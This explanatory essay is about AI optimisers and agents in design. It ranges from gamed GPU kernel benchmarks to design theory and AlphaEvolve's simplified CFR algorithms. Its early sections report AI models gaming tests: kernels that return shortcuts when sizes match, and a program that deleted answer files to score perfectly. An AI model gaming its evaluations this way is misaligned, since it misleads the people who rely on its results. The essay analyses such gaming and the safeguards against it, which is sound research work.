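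These low figures suggest that results for separate kernels can give too favourable an impression, though they do not measure gaming, since many kernels probably failed because the tasks were hard. Gaming a kernel also brings less benefit in the real system. The ReLU shortcut would make a neural network less accurate if its size check matched. If the check didn't match, the kernel would be correct but no longer 374 times as fast.

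Such tests can hide real improvements too. If a kernel accounts for 5% of a program's running time, doubling its speed makes the whole program only 2.6% faster, which may be hard to distinguish from noise. The tests also cover only the models and workloads the engineers try.

A prototype can reveal errors in the simulator, as it did for Bi and colleagues' smallest wavelength splitter. But testing a prototype covers only one device in one set of conditions. Thompson tested every candidate on real hardware, and his circuit still came to depend on the particular hardware he used. Bird and Layzell's receiver passed its tests on a real board but would have failed in a shielded room.

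Thompson proposed evaluating each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so this would not slow the search down. A circuit would score well only if it worked in all these conditions. He thought this approach would probably succeed, but he could not be certain because no set of chips can include every combination of conditions.

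### Extra constraints and hardware limits

When people discover a gap, they usually add a rule to close it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved, so he instead scored them by how far the lowest block of the body rose from the ground. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole and tipped over, which swung the foot high into the air. They scored almost ten times as high without jumping.

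New rules can also exclude good designs. SOL-ExecBench bans kernels that run several streams of work at once, to stop agents from hiding work from the timer. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because they think the most demanding language model kernels gain little from multiple streams.

Hardware limits like those in CANN Bench are a more general safeguard, because they apply whatever exploit a kernel uses. In the ReLU test, a kernel that does the full computation has to read 6.4 GB of data and write another 6.4 GB. The chip's memory transfers 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A 374-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took a full second, which is implausible for such a simple step.

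A result below the limit isn't proof of gaming, though, because in the three tasks whose output is always zero, a legitimate solution can skip almost all the work. The limit also doesn't expose a cheating kernel that is slower than the limit.

Researchers can also look for gaps before the real search begins. Lin and colleagues ran their agents on every candidate problem and removed the ones that the agents could game. People also have to review any kernel that the team proposes as a new baseline. The agents could build on one another's accepted solutions, so one undetected trick could spread. GenProg once produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. The evaluator then gave a perfect score to that program and to all the others in the population.

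### Do more capable agents exploit gaps more often?

An optimiser does not have to understand a test to exploit it. The search that produced the empty list changed programs blindly and kept those that passed more tests. A capable language model can exploit a test in far fewer attempts. GPT-5.5 had only five per task. The prompt included the code that would generate the test inputs, from which the model could infer that none would be negative.

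The 2026 evidence does not clearly show that the best models game tests more often. GPT-5.5 wrote the most extreme shortcut and recognised all three zero-output tasks, but it also had the highest share of tasks with a correct kernel after the hidden tests, at 98.4%. Greater ability seems to have helped it find both shortcuts and legitimate solutions. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose kernels averaged about half the speed of PyTorch's, each wrote at least one of the four gamed kernels that passed the hidden tests.

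Zhang and colleagues write that leading models increasingly game their evaluations. But they tested all seven models in the same month, so their own results can't show a trend. We also can't compare their figures directly with NVIDIA's 14.5%, because NVIDIA's agents could submit code repeatedly and learn from the results, while the models in KernelBench-Verified could not. Giving a model more attempts may increase gaming as much as greater ability does.

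What an agent knows about its test also affects whether it takes shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompts for the four gamed kernels, the new versions no longer contained the same shortcuts. Four kernels are too few to estimate how well this works in general, and withholding the dimensions prevents legitimate optimisation for a known size.

To measure the effect of ability, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models the same tasks, information and number of attempts, then count the kernels that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. They would also have to separate shortcuts from honest mistakes, which may be harder. The two AI judges disagreed about 42 of the 453 kernels, and people overruled them on two of the six on which they agreed.

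## How much of the design is done by whoever writes the specification?

Writing a specification and closing its gaps both take engineering skill. If most of the skill in design goes into this work, an optimiser that beats engineers under a fixed specification outperforms them only at the easier part of design. Writers on design raised this objection long before language models existed.

### Problems that change as people work on them

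Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as where to build a freeway. People can state a tame problem in full before they solve it, but what they need to know about a wicked one depends on the solution they have in mind. Someone who blames poverty on a lack of skills will study schools, while someone who blames bad health will study clinics. Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, and people with different interests disagree about which solutions are good.

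Rittel and Webber called choosing an optimiser's search space, constraints and measure of performance "the wicked part of the problem". They thought this was very likely more essential than the search that follows.

But they were writing about social policy. They grouped mechanical engineering design with chess and mathematics, as fields in which people can try several versions without penalty. A kernel is fairly tame by that standard, since a bad version wastes a few seconds on a test machine, whereas nobody can build a freeway as a trial and then easily correct it.

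Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, brought the objection closer to engineering. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (Schön, 1983), he distinguished problem solving from *problem setting*, in which people decide what to pay attention to and what would count as an improvement. Engineers may know how to build a road well without knowing which road to build. If the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, they have to reconsider what the problem was.

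Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote the best-known account of design as a search for the best available option, *The Sciences of the Artificial* (third edition, 1996). One of his examples, which standard mathematics can solve, is to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough vitamins and minerals, stays within 2,000 calories a day and includes rutabaga at most once a week. In *The Design Process*, Schön (1990) objected that Simon took the structure of such problems as given, when designers make and remake it as they work. He thought well-defined problems mostly appeared late in a project, for example when a company has settled the formula of a fabric softener and only has to choose the perfume.

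Dorst and Cross (2001) observed this in *Creativity in the design process*. They gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. The designers could request information sheets, which were vague and inconsistent in places, as real information is.

All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently and kept changing it. After 26 minutes, one considered replacing the train's bins with a hole in the floor. He then learned that the toilets already emptied onto the track, was shocked, and decided to change that too. His design received the highest score for creativity. Another designer noticed that the brief asked for a "system", expanded the task to include emptying the bins, and later cut it back. His design received the highest overall score.

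Dorst and Cross concluded that the problem and the solution develop together. A designer notices a pattern in the information and uses it to sketch part of a solution, which changes how they see the problem. In their study, the pattern was that newspapers made up 40% of the litter, which led to the idea of collecting them separately.

The study is good evidence that designers reinterpret their briefs, but not that this improves their designs, because the lowest-scoring designers did it too. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that similar episodes occurred regularly in team design. However, the review *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)* found that researchers use "co-evolution" for several distinct ideas.

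### Simon's reply

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, accepted much of the objection. He wrote that there are hardly any well-structured problems in the world, only ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a problem solver. He also agreed that people put much of their effort into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the prepared problem.

Simon denied that preparing a design problem requires a different kind of thinking from solving it. An architect designing a house starts with little more than a budget and the family's needs. Thinking about the house reminds the architect that it needs heating, which brings to mind the winter temperature and the choice of fuels. The architect works on one small, fairly clear problem at a time and keeps recalling more goals, constraints and options. Simon thought a program could do the same by alternating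 between search and retrieval from a large memory.

This partly answers Schön, because the structure of the problem changes during the work. But it is better at explaining how a designer retrieves a useful way of seeing the problem than how anyone first comes up with one. The process it describes is also freer than the searches in this field, which keep the same objective and tests throughout a run.

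Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also argued against the claim that all the real work lies in the preparation. If it did, only the first of several similar tasks would be difficult, because the solver could reuse the same structure for the rest.

Solving a problem can be harder than writing its specification. Multiplying 4×4 matrices is a clear example. After Strassen's work in 1969, anyone could have asked for a scheme that works on blocks and uses fewer than 49 multiplications, but nobody found one for 56 years.

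### What people supplied in each case

The table divides the work in five of the cases described earlier.

| Artefact | Supplied by people | Supplied by the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's ST5 antenna | Simulator, scoring formula, size and weight limits, instructions for building a wire, four-arm symmetry | Lengths and angles of the wire, and where it branched |
| AlphaEvolve's 4×4 matrix scheme | Equations, exact checker, a standard solver as the starting program | A better solver, which then found the scheme |
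| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simulator, frequency ranges, hardware limits, a grid template for layouts | The layout and its settings |
| JustGoal's kernels | The operation, input shape, target speed and final tests | The first version, working tests, timing code and search strategy |
| Frostbite processor | The 25 programs used to measure it | The method of computing, detailed specification and circuit |

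People wrote nearly everything for the antenna except the design itself, whereas the newer agents also did much of that other writing. Davis complained that readers couldn't tell how much human set-up lay behind AlphaEvolve's results. The same is true of other systems, so the list of human contributions is probably incomplete.

The choice of representation sometimes mattered more than the search. After researchers rewrote the uncertainty inequality, for example, searches improved the bound about 20 times as much as before.

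However, models can now change a representation too. People gave OpenAI's model the goal of finding a lower exponent for matrix multiplication, but the model itself abandoned the laser method to reach 9/4.

Agents have made less progress in deciding what the goal should be. JustGoal's agent writes its own correctness tests, but it can work them out from the definition of the operation. Deciding whether users need a faster kernel or one that uses less memory is a different task. Frostbite's agents invented far more, but people still chose the programs that determined what counted as a good processor.

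### What people added after the search

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), from Google DeepMind, shows what people can contribute after a search has finished. Li, Schultz and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. These algorithms look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The score is *exploitability*, the average amount that players could gain by making such a change. Lower scores are better, and zero means the strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

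One family of algorithms, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), goes through the game many times. In each round it calculates the *regret* for every action, which is how much better the player would have done by choosing that action. If R(a) is the total regret for action a so far, the next strategy chooses a with probability

max(R(a), 0) / (sum of max(R, 0) over all actions)

If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, the player raises three-quarters of the time, calls a quarter of the time and never folds. The final strategy is an average of those from all the rounds.

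Li and colleagues chose the score, the starting program, four small training games and a limit of 1,000 rounds. They also split the algorithm into three parts that AlphaEvolve could rewrite: adding up the regrets, turning them into a strategy, and averaging the strategies. All known variants of CFR fit into this search space.

The evolved algorithm, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than seven human-designed versions on 15 of 18 games, 14 of which were not used in the search. It was also complicated, so Li and colleagues removed its components one at a time to find out which mattered. They reported averages of logarithms over the middle half of the games, which the table converts into multiples of VAD-CFR's exploitability.

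| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | 7× | 1.07× |
| No boost to new regrets | 9× | 1.6× |
| No prediction of the next regret | 11 million× | 8× |
| No separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000× | 12× |
| No delay before averaging | 180,000× | 100× |
| Simplified version, WOP-CFR | 6× | 0.76× |

The simplified version keeps the three components that mattered most on the test games. One leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, because the early strategies are poor. Another counts part of the latest regret twice, as a guess at what will happen next.

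The third component shrinks old regrets before adding new ones. In round t, it multiplies a positive total by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and a negative one by t^−0.1/(t^−0.1 + 1). In round 100, this leaves 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so an action that did badly early on can soon be tried again.

On the test games, WOP-CFR's exploitability was 24% lower than VAD-CFR's, although on the training games it was six times as high. AlphaEvolve had fitted some of VAD-CFR to the four training games, and the researchers removed much of that fitted material. They simplified an algorithm from another family in the same way. Algorithms in this family build a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to a mixture of the existing ones. The simplified version had about 13% lower exploitability on the test games than AlphaEvolve's.

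The 24% may be a little too favourable. Every component in the table helped on the training games, so the researchers seem to have used the test results when they decided what to drop. If so, the test games were not properly held out for WOP-CFR. The training and test sets also share three families of games, and all the results come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

The simplified version may still be fitted to the specification in another way. The 500-round delay is half of the 1,000 rounds that Li and colleagues allowed. In a run of 400 rounds, WOP-CFR would never start averaging. Testing on new games can't reveal this kind of fitting if every test lasts 1,000 rounds too.

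The search found the combination that made the algorithm work, although human researchers had already used discounting and prediction in earlier versions of CFR. People then recognised which parts were worth keeping and made the algorithm easier to understand, which Li and colleagues say took human judgement. They consider such searches most useful for proposing ideas that researchers then test and simplify.

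Some of this later work made up for what the score had left out. The researchers wanted a simple algorithm that worked for many games, but the score rewarded only low exploitability in four games. A search that also rewarded short programs and used more games might have done some of the simplification. A program could also remove components and rerun the tests, though someone would still have to decide how much performance to give up for simplicity.

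### Which engineers has the optimiser beaten?

Many engineers also work to someone else's specification. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed battleships. Senior officers first chose the speed, range, guns and armour. Specialists in engines, torpedoes, navigation and other subjects then worked out their own parts, with about 14 departments involved in the final details. If an optimiser designs a better propeller than the propeller specialists to the same requirements, it has beaten them in a fair comparison.

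It has not done everything needed to design the ship. According to the same account, the hardest stage came when the departments found that their requirements conflicted and met to decide which compromises would harm the ship least. We learn little about whether an optimiser could make these compromises when it wins under a fixed specification, because somebody has already made them before the search begins.

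The genetic algorithm in the ST5 search produced an antenna good enough for a space mission, but it could not have noticed that the new orbit required a different kind of antenna. A language model knows much more about the world and might notice, but researchers would have to test that ability separately from its ability to optimise a design.

To test an agent, researchers could give it the vague brief and inconsistent information sheets from Dorst and Cross's experiment, then mix its design with those of human designers for judges to score. In the original study, five judges agreed reasonably well on overall quality, with a reliability of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges can't score thousands of candidates, so this would work better as a final test than as a way to evaluate candidates during a search.

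The judges would also need to know which ideas are common. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, and each believed the idea was original. So did all 21 students given the same assignment in earlier studies. An agent that proposed separate collection would only have matched these designers and students.
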